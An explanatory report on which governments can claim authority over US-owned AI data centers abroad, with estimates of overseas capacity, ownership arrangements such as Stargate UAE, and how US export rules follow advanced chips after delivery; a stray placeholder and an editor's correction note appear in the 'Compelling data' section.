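# US-owned AI data centers abroad: who controls the chips

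## Who can claim authority over a data center abroad

An AI data center is one or more buildings full of specialized processors and the power and cooling equipment that keeps them running. American companies run many of them outside the United States. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) catalogues 775 foreign projects, and American companies account for 48% of them by investment value. The companies build abroad because a trained AI model answers users faster from nearby and because electricity is a constraint at home. A grid connection can take years in parts of the United States, while some foreign governments offer abundant energy, quick permits and large subsidies, according to the think tank Brookings in *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026).

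A US-owned data center abroad falls under at least two governments. The host country, where it is located, can act through its local courts, police and power grid. The United States has authority over the owner, whose headquarters and executives are American, and US export rules still apply to the chips after they leave the country. A third government may also have a claim because of the data center's customers.

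### What the building contains and who owns it

The processors are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations in parallel. The American company Nvidia designs most of them. Technicians mount the chips in servers, stack the servers in racks and wire the racks together so that thousands of chips can work on one job. The largest sites need electricity on the scale of gigawatts, and a failure of the cooling, the transformers or the generators can take the whole cluster offline. Anyone who controls the power supply therefore has some control over the chips, even without physical access to them.

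Some of a data center's most valuable contents are digital. Alongside the chips, Brookings lists proprietary software, training data and model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Unlike servers, which someone has to carry out of the building, weights can be stolen or protected remotely. A thief can copy them over the network and leave the original in place, and an owner who fears for the building can delete them from another continent.

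The land may belong to the host state, the building to a local developer, the chips to an American cloud company or to a lender that leases them out, and the cloud service to another firm. The three roles that matter most for questions of authority are the owner, which holds title to the chips, the operator, which runs the facility or the cloud service, and the tenant, which is the customer that uses the computing power. A hyperscaler (a very large cloud company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google) that trains its own model on its own chips fills all three. Elsewhere different companies fill these roles, so calling a site "American" can leave unclear what about it is American. Richardson and colleagues count a company as an operator if it runs the site or provides the cloud service, but not if it supplied only money or hardware. By that rule, if a national telephone company runs a data center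 full of Nvidia chips for its own government, the data center has no American operator.

### Three grounds for a claim

Jurisdiction is a state's legal authority over people and things. *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction* (Ryngaert, 2021) describes three kinds: jurisdiction to prescribe (make law that applies to someone), to adjudicate (apply that law, mainly through courts) and to enforce (compel obedience). A state can easily have jurisdiction to prescribe without jurisdiction to enforce.

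Territory is the oldest and least disputed basis for making law. The *Restatement (Fourth)*, the American Law Institute's summary of US foreign relations law, recognizes a state's jurisdiction over "persons, property, and conduct within its territory" (reproduced in the open casebook H2O under *Territorial Principle*). This covers a data center's staff, machines and computing in the host state. The same text also accepts jurisdiction over conduct elsewhere that has a substantial effect inside the state. The European Union uses access to its market, requiring foreign companies that want to do business there to follow its data protection rules. Ryngaert's *International jurisdiction law* treats this as using a territorial connection to govern activity worldwide. A government can therefore gain some authority over a data center that it does not host.

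The second ground is nationality. According to the Restatement, quoted in H2O's *Active Personality (Defendant Nationality) Principle*, a state may regulate the conduct of its nationals abroad. Companies count as nationals for this purpose. Ryngaert calls the principle largely uncontested. Richardson and colleagues call data center operators "jurisdictional hooks" because a government with no territorial claim to a site can still give orders to the company that runs it. The United States and China both have laws requiring their companies to hand over data wherever they store it. The US law, the CLOUD Act of 2018, applies to providers under US jurisdiction and to the data they control.

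A company usually has the nationality of the place where it is incorporated. A hyperscaler may well own a foreign data center through a local subsidiary, which makes the legal owner a national of the host country. The United States then has to base its claim to authority on the parent company. Some US rules avoid this difficulty with a headquarters test, which depends on where a company or its ultimate parent is based.

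The third ground applies only to goods, and the United States relies on it heavily. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover American products and many foreign-made ones that depend on American technology, and they continue to apply after the sale. A resale from one foreign country to another can therefore require an American license, just as the first shipment did. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces these rules, announced a further rule to stop customers from getting around the restrictions by renting chips in third countries, where BIS (2026) said remote access had become increasingly possible. Under that rule, using a chip can violate American law because of who the user is, even if the chip never moves.

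The announcement refers to "advanced super intelligence (SI) chips and servers", which means AI chips and servers. An executive order of September 29, 2026 told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" in their non-statutory documents. The law firm Wiley, in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), explains that the new term covers the existing statutory definition of AI, and that statutes and regulations already in force keep their wording. In the industry, "superintelligence" means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. Agencies have not used the new term consistently. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both terms on the same State Department page.

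International law probably does not recognize a state's claim to authority over goods abroad based only on their origin. Ryngaert finds five accepted grounds for jurisdiction in state practice: territory, the nationality of the person who acts, the nationality of the victim, the state's own security, and a universal interest in suppressing certain grave offenses. A product's origin is not one of them. This would matter little under the *Lotus* judgment of 1927, in which an international court left states wide freedom to legislate for conduct abroad unless a rule forbade it. But practice has tended to follow a stricter view, from a 1935 Harvard research project, that a state needs a positive ground. Under that view, the United States would have to justify its chip rules on one of the five grounds, most obviously security.

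The Restatement uses a looser test, which requires a "genuine connection" between the state and what it regulates. It is debatable whether American design work in a chip made in a Taiwanese factory counts as such a connection. The closest comparison is probably with dollar payments. US courts have claimed jurisdiction over foreign dealings because a bank in New York cleared the dollars. Ryngaert objects that the financial system is so complex that the people involved may not foresee that American law applies to them. A company that buys thousands of export-controlled servers can hardly claim it did not expect American law to apply, so the case for jurisdiction seems stronger for chips than for dollar payments, at least on this point.

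If a federal statute cannot be read consistently with international law, US courts apply the statute, as Ryngaert notes in discussing the Restatement. An American judge may therefore never decide whether international law permits the US to claim authority over a data center abroad. A weak basis in international law matters more outside the US, where Washington may need help from a host government that never accepted the claim.

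The legal grounds also correspond to three measures of how independent a country's AI computing is. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu describe them in *AI Compute Sovereignty*: how much of the computing is on the country's territory, the nationality of the data centers' owners, and the nationality of the chip vendors. A government can improve the first by attracting construction and the second by favoring local companies. The third is much harder to change because a single chipmaker supplies almost all the hardware, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*.

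### When the claims collide

No ground for jurisdiction outranks another. Ryngaert writes that even territory has no formal priority, so several states can hold valid claims to the same data center and none has to give way. Lawyers have looked for a rule to decide between such claims. The Restatement's third edition (1987) held that international law required a state to weigh its interest against those of the other states and to defer if its own claim was unreasonable. The fourth edition (2018) reduced this to a principle for interpreting American statutes. Ryngaert agrees that too few states had followed the earlier rule to make it binding, but he argues that general principles such as non-intervention still impose some restraint.

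A host country's own rules may give little protection against American law. In 1993 the US Supreme Court applied American antitrust law to British reinsurers that Britain already regulated, reasoning that the two countries' laws did not conflict.

The ability to enforce a claim settles most conflicts over authority. A state can generally enforce its laws only on its own territory, and beyond it depends on other states' cooperation. According to Richardson and colleagues, whether a state's claim over a data center gives it control therefore depends on enforcement power, international agreements and the company's cooperation. The company's cooperation matters a great deal because a cloud company can act in countries where its government cannot. A company served with a court order in Seattle can retrieve files from its server in Frankfurt without any American official crossing a border. If two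 governments give the owner conflicting orders, it will be tempted to obey the one that can hurt it more.

A state with no legal claim to a data center can still disrupt it by force. Iran was neither the host nor the owner's home state when its drones damaged three Amazon data center facilities in the Middle East on March 1, 2026. The strikes cut power and set off fire suppression systems that caused water damage.

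"Control" is in any case too coarse a word, because a government may hold one power over a data center and lack the next. Five are worth separating:

- Blocking new chips. This works on the exporter, before the machines arrive. The November rule requires licenses for advanced AI chips sent to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying recipients that have a US headquarters, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A block does nothing to chips already in the racks, though it bites harder as they age.
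- Choosing tenants. Here the government needs the operator, which opens and closes customer accounts and has to find out who is behind them. The same rule requires a license for chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China.
- Compelling data. An order is useful only against someone who can read the data. Encryption makes data unreadable to outsiders, as S&P_PLACEHOLDER

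An operator without the customer's encryption keys may have no readable data to hand over, according to S&P Global. The operator can shut down a service remotely through software, and the landlord or the grid company can do so by cutting the power, but a government usually has to order one of them to act. Seizing the machines requires people on site. Brookings notes that single GPUs such as Nvidia's H100 are portable enough to smuggle, while some larger AI processors are much harder to steal.

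### One building, three governments

Suppose an American cloud company leases a hall near Abu Dhabi from a local developer, fills it with its own Nvidia servers, and rents some of them to a German drug company. The American company owns and operates the servers, and the German company is the tenant.

| Government | Grounds for its claim | What it can reach on its own territory |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Nationality of the owner; export rules on the chips | The owner's headquarters, executives and money; Nvidia |
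| United Arab Emirates | Territory | The hall, the machines, the power supply, local staff |
| Germany and the EU | Nationality of the tenant; the EU market | The tenant; the owner's European business |

If an American prosecutor wants the drug company's files, the order goes to the data center owner's headquarters, where an engineer can copy any files the owner can read. German authorities may object that EU data law forbids the transfer, and they can penalize the owner's European business. Emirati authorities may also object, and their penalties would fall on the staff in Abu Dhabi.

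If a Chinese group bought the drug company, the tenant's ultimate parent would be headquartered in China. If the computing power is significant, the data center's owner could then need an American license to keep serving a customer it has had for years. This could happen even if nothing in the data center changed and neither the Emirates nor Germany objected.

In a more serious dispute, the Emirates could order the developer to lock the doors and keep the servers. The United States would have two good arguments for its authority but no one in the building to enforce it. The owner could still log in to delete the model weights and shut down the service, as long as the network connection lasted. The Emirates would then still have the hardware, but the United States could refuse to license any more of it.

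*Correction for the editor: delete the stray marker "S&P_PLACEHOLDER" in the "Compelling data" item; the sentence reads correctly without it.*

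## How much AI capacity US companies run abroad, and under what ownership

Few data center projects disclose how many AI chips they hold, so estimates of what American companies run abroad rely on indirect measures such as construction budgets, electricity and property accounts. The best available figures suggest that roughly a fifth of the world's data center capacity is outside the United States and run by American companies, though the true share could be nearly twice that. These figures include some capacity that does not exist yet, and American companies often run machines in buildings they don't own.

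### The study of 775 projects

Richardson and colleagues assembled their dataset in the second and third quarters of 2024. They asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute projects", such as data centers, supercomputers or partnerships with large companies. If they got no clear answer, they searched Google and industry databases. They found projects in 123 countries and recorded 26 variables for each project, including the operator's nationality and the budget. They reviewed the entries by hand.

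Computing power would be the ideal measure, but most projects did not publish it. The study instead uses reported investment, on the assumption that a data center with twice the budget has twice the computing power. This is a crude measure because large buyers get discounts, construction wages differ between countries, and the dollar figures are not adjusted for inflation. The $360 billion total also includes both data centers already in operation and ones that companies or governments had only announced.

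US companies operated 18% of the projects, which accounted for 48% of the investment. Among projects with reported AI uses, they operated 27% of the projects, with 56% of the investment. This suggests that US companies run the larger sites, but some of the gap may arise because hyperscalers tend to announce their budgets, and projects without a published budget add nothing to the investment total. Operators from third countries (neither the host country, the United States nor China) ran 12% of the projects, or about ninety data centers, with about 0% of the investment. Those data centers may be very small, but it is more likely that many of them never published a budget.

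The largest gap in the data concerns the operators themselves. For 36% of the investment, the researchers could not identify any operator. If none of that money belongs to projects with American operators, the US share stays at 48%. If all of it does, the share is 84%. Leaving the unidentified part out altogether gives 48 out of 64, or 75%. The same arithmetic works for the study's other measures:

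| Measure | US operator | No operator identified | Highest possible US share | US share where the operator is known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All projects, by investment | 48% | 36% | 84% | 75% |
| AI projects, by investment | 56% | 25% | 81% | 75% |
| All projects, by number | 18% | 53% | 71% | 38% |
| AI projects, by number | 27% | 48% | 75% | 52% |

The 75% figure holds for the whole dataset only if the unidentified projects have the same mix of operators as the rest. That assumption probably overstates the American share, since a press release about a site that Microsoft or Amazon will run would probably name the company. But Richardson and colleagues point out that many of the projects were still plans, and plans often have no announced operator. Some of the contracts to run those sites will have gone to American companies later.

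The 48% figure is a minimum only for this dataset. Some governments deliberately underreport their computing projects, and the researchers had particular trouble with China, so a complete count could lower the American share. But the search question may have understated that share. Its focus on "sovereign" projects favored those with government backing and could have missed ordinary commercial cloud sites, where American companies are strong.

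The share of investment under foreign operators is closer to 49% than to the study's figure of about 53%. That figure combines 48% under American operators with 5% under Chinese operators, but most of the 5% is Chinese companies running data centers inside China, where they are not foreign. Chinese operators outside China account for only 1%.

Richardson and colleagues convert these shares into shares of world capacity using an outside estimate that 54% of capacity is on US soil. American operators run 48% of the remaining 46%, or about 22% of the world total. The study concludes that the US government could have some legal authority over about 76% of the world's computing capacity (54% plus 22%), or 80% for AI. With the 84% upper limit in place of 48%, American-run capacity abroad would be 39% of the world total.

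The calculation combines two figures that do not quite match in scope. The 54% describes hyperscale data centers, which held only 48% of all data center capacity at the end of 2025, according to *Hyperscale Operators to Account for 67% of all Data Center Capacity* by Synergy Research Group, the market research firm that also produced the 54% estimate. The other figure comes from the budgets of a much more varied set of projects. Still, the calculation implies that 29% of the capacity within American reach is abroad (22 of the 76 points), and Google's parent company, Alphabet, reports a similar share for its own assets. It held 25% of its long-lived assets outside the United States at the end of 2025, or $66.5 billion out of $261.8 billion, according to its *Information about Segments and Geographic Areas* (2026). Those assets include offices as well as data centers, so the similarity may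 be partly luck.

### Running and planned capacity in 2026

The dataset predates most of the AI construction boom. Hyperscale operators spent $142 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2025, according to TechInsights' *Hyperscale Spending Spree is Driving Dramatic Growth in Data Center Capacity*. At that rate, they would spend as much as the dataset's $360 billion total in about eight months.

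Much of the new capacity was built in the United States. The US share of hyperscale capacity rose from 52% to 55% in the three years to late 2025, by the same count. Synergy Research Group's *US Rises Again as Synergy Updates Its Ranking* (2026) lists five foreign markets among the twenty largest hyperscale markets, down from seven two years earlier. Dublin is the only European market still on the list. Tokyo and Sydney dropped out in the past year.

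American companies have kept expanding abroad. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold 57% of the world's hyperscale capacity, and each has data centers in many countries. Synergy Research Group names Johor in Malaysia and Jakarta in Indonesia among the fastest-growing markets. S&P Global's *Hyperscalers continue global data center expansion despite geopolitical tensions* (2026) reports that six large cloud providers, five American and one Chinese, increased their number of cloud regions (groups of data centers that each serve one area) by 7% in 2025, almost double the pace of 2024. Indonesia and Mexico gained two regions each, and the providers have announced several more for Saudi Arabia. Alphabet's assets grew by 46% abroad and 41% in the US in 2025.

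None of these figures separates AI chips from ordinary servers. Microsoft has, however, given a chip count for the United Arab Emirates, where it needed US export licenses. In November 2025 it reported having accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips there. The A100, a chip from 2020, is used here as a unit of computing power. The number of physical chips is lower because Microsoft's machines use a mix of A100s and the newer, more powerful H100s and H200s. Further licenses, approved in September 2025, allow Microsoft to ship the equivalent of 60,400 more A100s in the form of Nvidia's more advanced GB300s, which would nearly quadruple its computing power in the country. This is planned capacity until the servers are installed, since a license only permits shipment.

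Microsoft expected to spend more than $4.6 billion on Emirati data centers between 2023 and the end of 2025, and it plans to spend more than $5.5 billion from 2026 through 2029. The often-quoted total of $15.2 billion also includes local operating costs and a $1.5 billion stake in G42, an Emirati AI company.

Amazon's capacity in the Gulf has shrunk since the start of 2026. Iranian strikes in March damaged three of its data centers, two in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and its cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

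Stargate UAE, the biggest foreign project involving OpenAI and Oracle, is still mostly a plan. It is a 1-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, priced at about $30 billion. OpenAI promised the first 200 megawatts for 2026 in *Introducing Stargate UAE*. Construction began in 2025, and in September 2026 they were still due by the end of the year. The cluster is the first phase of a 5-gigawatt campus. The campus figure used in headlines is 25 times the capacity that OpenAI and Oracle expected to have running by the end of 2026.

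Even at full size, the campus would be much smaller than what companies are adding in the United States, where projects in the pipeline total around 45 gigawatts, according to Synergy Research Group's *Synergy Reports that U.S. Data Center Capacity Will Continue to Balloon* (2026). Almost half of the nearly 1,500 large data centers in the worldwide pipeline are in the United States. The rest belong to both US and foreign companies, so the count doesn't directly measure how much capacity US companies will run abroad.

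### Why the companies build abroad

Companies and analysts most often cite the shortage of electricity at home as the reason for building abroad. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, a report for the think tank CNAS, warns that without adequate safeguards, undemocratic countries with ready energy and capital could overtake the United States in computing power. The Abu Dhabi campus is to draw on nuclear, solar and gas power. But the UAE's energy supply is limited too, and at full capacity the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*.

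Although power is short in the United States, the country still connects new data centers faster than most others, according to Brookings. American developers also increasingly build power plants next to their data centers to avoid waiting for a grid connection, although gas turbines are scarce. A company that goes abroad only for electricity therefore needs a host country that can provide it unusually quickly, as the Gulf states have tried to do.

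Being close to customers is a more lasting reason for companies to build abroad. Nearly half the world's population lives within 3,200 kilometers of the UAE, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Light travels through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a signal needs at least 32 milliseconds to cover that distance and return. The minimum for a round trip between Mumbai and the data centers of Northern Virginia is about 130 milliseconds. Users who wait several seconds for a written answer will hardly notice the difference, but it matters more in spoken conversation or when a program sends a model hundreds of requests one after another. Nearby data centers also reduce the cost of carrying data across oceans.

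Latency matters for inference, the computing that answers users' requests. No customer is waiting while a new model trains, and Brookings describes training as far less dependent on location. The reason for putting a huge training cluster in the Gulf must therefore be something other than latency, usually power or money.

Gulf governments have large sovereign wealth funds, which can pay for data center buildings and also invest in the AI companies that will use them. The Stargate UAE agreement included Emirati investment in Stargate's American data centers. In November 2026, regional funds were reportedly discussing a share in an OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). An AI company that depends on private investors has an obvious interest in building where some of them want it to build.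 Microsoft, by contrast, stressed that it was spending its $15.2 billion in the UAE and had not raised it there. It gave local demand as a reason to expand, estimating that 59% of the population uses generative AI.

The last reason is opposition in American communities, where residents object that data centers use a lot of electricity and water and create few jobs. Some counties have already suspended new construction. Bipartisan bills to suspend it statewide are advancing in several states, and some governors are considering or introducing taxes on data centers' energy use, according to Brookings. But companies can meet the same objections abroad. Dublin, Amsterdam and Singapore have slipped in Synergy's rankings because of local constraints, and protests from citizens and governments have stalled projects in Latin America and Europe. In the 775-project dataset, 12% of projects had reported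 setbacks such as delays or cancellations, compared with 30% in Malaysia, 27% in Ireland and 25% in France and the Netherlands.

The US share of hyperscale capacity is rising, so none of these pressures seems to have pushed the industry out of the country yet. Companies seem to be building abroad as well as at home.

### Four ownership arrangements

In the simplest arrangement, an American company owns the building and the chips and runs them itself. It decides who may enter, which software the servers run and which customers get accounts. The host country still provides the grid connection and policing. According to Synergy Research Group, almost 60% of hyperscale capacity at the end of 2025 was in data centers that the operators built and owned. That figure is worldwide and dominated by large sites in the United States, and the proportion abroad may well be lower.

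The rest of hyperscale capacity is in leased buildings. Typically the American company brings its own servers, and the landlord provides the space, power and cooling. The company keeps ownership of the chips and control over software and customers. It gives up some physical control, because the landlord's staff maintain the electrical equipment and may hold keys to the building.

How much leasing matters depends on the landlord. In November 2025, Microsoft and G42 announced a 200-megawatt expansion in the UAE, with the first capacity due before the end of 2026. Khazna Data Centers, a unit of G42, will deliver it. Microsoft holds export licenses for the chips, so it will probably supply them while Khazna provides the buildings. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, so Microsoft could find it hard to rely on its landlord in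 a dispute with the UAE government. Microsoft's stake in G42 gives it some influence over the company, but not control.

In a third arrangement, the American company rents computing power from a local firm that owns the chips and runs the data center. The American company controls its own models and data, and it can delete them or stop paying when the contract allows. The local firm controls the machines and can rent them to someone else once the contract ends. A US government order to the American company would not directly bind the local firm, although US export rules would still cover the chips.

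Renting capacity lets a company expand sooner than it could by building its own data centers. Alphabet warned investors in the *Item 1A Risk Factors* of its annual report that it was entering "significant leasing arrangements with third party operators" to meet demand for AI computing. The warning mentions higher costs, more complex operations and the risk that a counterparty will not meet its obligations. It does not separate leased buildings from rented chips, or foreign sites from American ones, so outsiders cannot tell how much of Google's foreign capacity depends on local firms.

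Stargate UAE belongs to a fourth type, in which a local company builds the data center and American companies run it. G42 is building it, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it, according to *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025), an official Emirati page on mohamedbinzayed.ae. G42 also pays for the buildings, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center*. OpenAI's announcement does not name the owner of the chips.

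As operators, OpenAI and Oracle should control the cluster's software and daily operations. The terms the two governments announced for the wider campus allow only American hyperscalers and approved cloud providers to use its computing power, and they set security conditions on the chips. The Emirati side still controls the land, the buildings and the construction schedule.

In 2026, after the Iranian attacks, Emirati officials began to revise the plan for the campus, and the later phases will probably be spread across several locations in the country, according to people who spoke to Reuters for a report in The Straits Times. G42 responded that work was progressing as planned and that the project's details were under continuous review. An American company that owned its site would have made such a decision itself, subject to local permits. OpenAI and Oracle can object to a new location or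 decline to operate there, but they would be negotiating with the owner of the buildings.

The 48% figure doesn't reflect these differences, because Richardson and colleagues classify projects by operator, not owner. Their list of American operators includes Equinix, for example, which mostly rents space to customers who bring their own servers. Stargate UAE would also count as entirely American, even though an Emirati company is paying for the buildings. Adding its $30 billion to the dataset would raise the US share of investment from 48% to 52%.

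## How US export law follows the chip

US export rules cover the advanced AI chips in a data center regardless of who owns the building or the servers. The rules require a license from BIS only for certain combinations of product, country, recipient and use, and the exporter has to work out whether a shipment is one of them. For example, a rack of Nvidia servers can go to an American company in Germany without a license, but it needs one if the buyer in Germany belongs to a Chinese group.

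### Checking a shipment

A server maker that wants to send a rack of Nvidia H100 GPUs to a data center in Johor, Malaysia, must first determine whether the servers are "subject to the EAR", the Export Administration Regulations. The regulations, as published by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), cover everything in the United States, all goods of US origin wherever they are, and some foreign-made goods. If the servers are covered, the exporter must go through the remaining checks to find out whether it needs a license.

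The exporter then classifies the product. Advanced chips fall under code 3A090, and servers that contain them fall under 4A090. Codes ending in ".z" cover similar hardware that the EAR list under another heading, such as encryption. The classification depends mainly on total processing performance (TPP), a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. BIS set the main threshold at 4,800 in 2023. An A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 4,992, just over the threshold. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers, for a TPP of roughly 15,800.

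The next check is the destination. The EAR sort countries into groups. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 restored earlier license requirements for advanced AI chips going to three groups: D:1 (countries of national security concern), D:4 (missile technology concern) and D:5 (US arms embargo). D:4 has long included the Gulf states, so Microsoft needed licenses for the UAE, although a separate rule has also applied to the UAE since July 2026. The November rule added Malaysia and four other countries. Germany and Japan are in none of these categories.

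The exporter also screens everyone involved in the sale, including the buyer, any middlemen and the final user. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and institutions it considers a security risk, and supplying them usually requires a license, even in a friendly country. Even if the recipient isn't listed, the exporter has to find out where it and its ultimate parent are headquartered.

The last check is what the recipient will do with the servers. Some uses, such as weapons of mass destruction, require a license wherever the recipient is. The November rule extended this requirement to data centers that supply significant computing power remotely to companies headquartered in Group D:5 or Macau. These controls depend on the exporter's "knowledge", which under the EAR includes awareness that such a use is highly probable, so not asking about the use gives a seller little protection.

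If none of the checks requires a license, the exporter can ship the rack. If one does, the exporter can look for a license exception (a standing permission for a defined kind of transaction) or apply to BIS for a license. The table shows the result for the same rack of H100s, assuming that no exception applies and that neither the lists nor the end use restricts the export.

| Data center in | Recipient | License needed? |
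|---|---|---|
| Germany | German or American company | No |
| Germany | Subsidiary of a Chinese company | Yes, because of the parent's headquarters |
| Malaysia | Malaysian company | Yes, because of the destination |
| Malaysia | Subsidiary of an American company | No, if the exporter meets the reporting requirements |
| Malaysia | Subsidiary of a Chinese company | Yes, on both grounds |
| A Group D:4 country | Subsidiary of an American company | Yes, because of the destination |

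A license usually comes with conditions. For certain chips going to China, a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register limits total shipments of a product to China and Macau to half the volume that the seller ships to American customers for use in the United States. The recipient must also run rigorous Know Your Customer checks to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. The same rule kept a presumption of denial for companies outside China whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. A Chinese company may therefore find it easier to get a license for these chips in Shanghai than in Johor, Malaysia.

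### Why the rules cover foreign-made chips

Most of Nvidia's advanced chips are made in Taiwan, but the foreign direct product rule brings them under the EAR. If the EAR covered only US-made goods and goods shipped from the United States, a Taiwanese factory could send the chips straight to a foreign buyer without involving BIS.

BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* lists two ways a foreign-made item can come under the EAR. The item may be the "direct product" of specified technology or software, such as a chip designed with controlled American software. Or it may be made in a plant that is itself a direct product of specified technology or software, or that has a major component that is. A factory that etches chips with the right kind of American machine can meet this description even if all its workers are Taiwanese. Because American design software and manufacturing equipment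 are so common in the industry, the rules cover practically every advanced AI chip a data center would buy.

The rule has several versions for different products and buyers. The version for advanced computing applies to every destination, and Morrison Foerster calls its survival in November 2026 a major development. The worldwide scope matters even where no license is needed. A GPU made in Taiwan can go to Germany without a license, but it is still subject to the EAR there. If the German buyer later sells it to a company in Malaysia, US law applies to that sale too.

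### After delivery

The EAR regulate exports, re-exports and in-country transfers. An export sends an item out of the United States. BIS defines a re-export as the shipment or transmission of a covered item from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer changes an item's user or use within one foreign country, even if the item doesn't move. For example, a Malaysian company that sells its data center's servers to the Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese group has made an in-country transfer and needs a license.

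An owner can keep running a server it received lawfully without getting new permission. It needs permission again for a new event, such as selling the server, moving it or changing its use. The original license may also restrict what the owner can do in the meantime.

These duties bind foreign owners because the EAR attach them to the item and the transaction, not only to Americans. A Malaysian company that has never done business in the United States can break US law by reselling a server to a neighbor. The United States cannot arrest anyone in Malaysia, but it can cut the company off from further American technology, which may well be enough to make a data center business comply.

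The EAR's General Prohibition Ten is broader and covers hardware that someone has already exported illegally. It bars anyone from knowingly buying, using, storing, financing or servicing an item in connection with a violation. A buyer who learns that its chips arrived without a required license may therefore be unable to use them lawfully. For a non-American owner, this could be worse than a fine, because the manufacturer and repair firms cannot lawfully service the chips either.

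### The headquarters test

Under a rule based only on destination, a Chinese company that cannot receive chips in Shanghai can set up a subsidiary in Singapore and receive them there. BIS addressed this in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). From November 17, 2023, an exporter needed a license to supply advanced AI chips to any company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Group D:5 or Macau, regardless of where the company received them.

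The test applies to the company at the top of the corporate structure. A Singaporean data center company with its own headquarters and a minority Chinese investor would seem to pass, while a wholly owned subsidiary of a Chinese group would fail even if all its staff and customers were Singaporean. An exporter can easily find the parent of a well-known company, but it has much more trouble with a recently founded private company owned by other private companies, which is the sort of buyer a smuggler would use.

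In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which moved the headquarters test for the most powerful chips into a new worldwide license requirement. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Because the test for these chips was now part of that rule, exporters had reason to ask whether BIS was still enforcing the test.

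On May 31, 2026, BIS confirmed in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the license requirement applied to Chinese-headquartered companies everywhere outside the United States. That included Singapore, the UAE and Malaysia, the examples given in Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026). BIS reasoned that the headquarters test dated from 2023, whereas the promise of non-enforcement covered only what the Diffusion Rule had added.

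Officials disagreed over whether there had ever been a gap. A BIS spokesperson told reporters that the requirements had been in place since 2023, according to Quartz (2026). Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, describes an 18-month gap in which Chinese companies may have bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licenses. Eighteen months looks too long, since the guidance came only about a year after the non-enforcement announcement and less than 17 months after the Diffusion Rule.

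BIS has the stronger legal argument, because an announcement about new requirements does not naturally cancel an old one. But under the guidance, "bona fide operators" of data centers who otherwise comply with the EAR need not stop using, storing, disposing of or servicing their chips because of the guidance, until BIS tells them otherwise. This concession is hard to explain if everyone had understood the law. The activities it covers closely match those prohibited by General Prohibition Ten. BIS seems to have suspected that some chips had reached Chinese-owned companies without licenses, and to have preferred not to shut down the data centers that held them.

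Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, point out that BIS made this concession without defining a bona fide operator or giving a date for further guidance. They also report that on May 12, 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, decided that the non-enforcement announcement was a "rule" and could not formally take effect until BIS submitted it to Congress. By then, companies had spent more than a year shipping chips worth billions of dollars, relying partly on that announcement, which was a press release. The decision changed little in practice because the office cannot make BIS enforce anything.

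### The AI Diffusion Rule and its limits on American companies

BIS never enforced its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (the Diffusion Rule), but the rule was stricter about American-owned data centers abroad than the present rules are. It required a license to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions. Eighteen allied countries, including Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom, could receive the chips fairly freely. Countries under arms embargo could expect to be refused. All other countries, including the Gulf states, India and most of Southeast Asia, could receive limited amounts.

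A large data center company could avoid applying for each shipment by becoming a "validated end user", an operator that BIS has approved in advance. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), companies headquartered in the United States or the 18 allies could seek "universal" status, which covered data centers in many countries. Companies headquartered elsewhere, except in Macau or Group D:5 countries, could seek only "national" status, one country at a time.

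Universal status came with limits on location. An American company had to keep at least half of its total AI computing power in the United States. It could place no more than a quarter outside the United States and the 18 allies, and no more than 7% in any one country in that outer group. A company with computing power equal to a million H100s could therefore have put the equivalent of up to 250,000 in the outer group, including up to 70,000 in Malaysia.

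Those limits would probably have affected future plans more than existing data centers. Microsoft's chips in the UAE in late 2025, plus those it had licenses to add, come to 81,900 A100 equivalents. To keep that below 7% of its worldwide total, Microsoft would have needed about 1.17 million A100 equivalents, or some 370,000 H100s by TPP. It very likely had more. The limits would have been a real problem for a company that wanted to put its largest training cluster in Abu Dhabi, or for a smaller American cloud company with most of its chips in one foreign country.

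The rule also created a control on the weights of some of the most advanced closed AI models, those whose developers do not publish the weights. This would have let BIS regulate such weights, as well as hardware, when an American company moved them into its foreign data centers.

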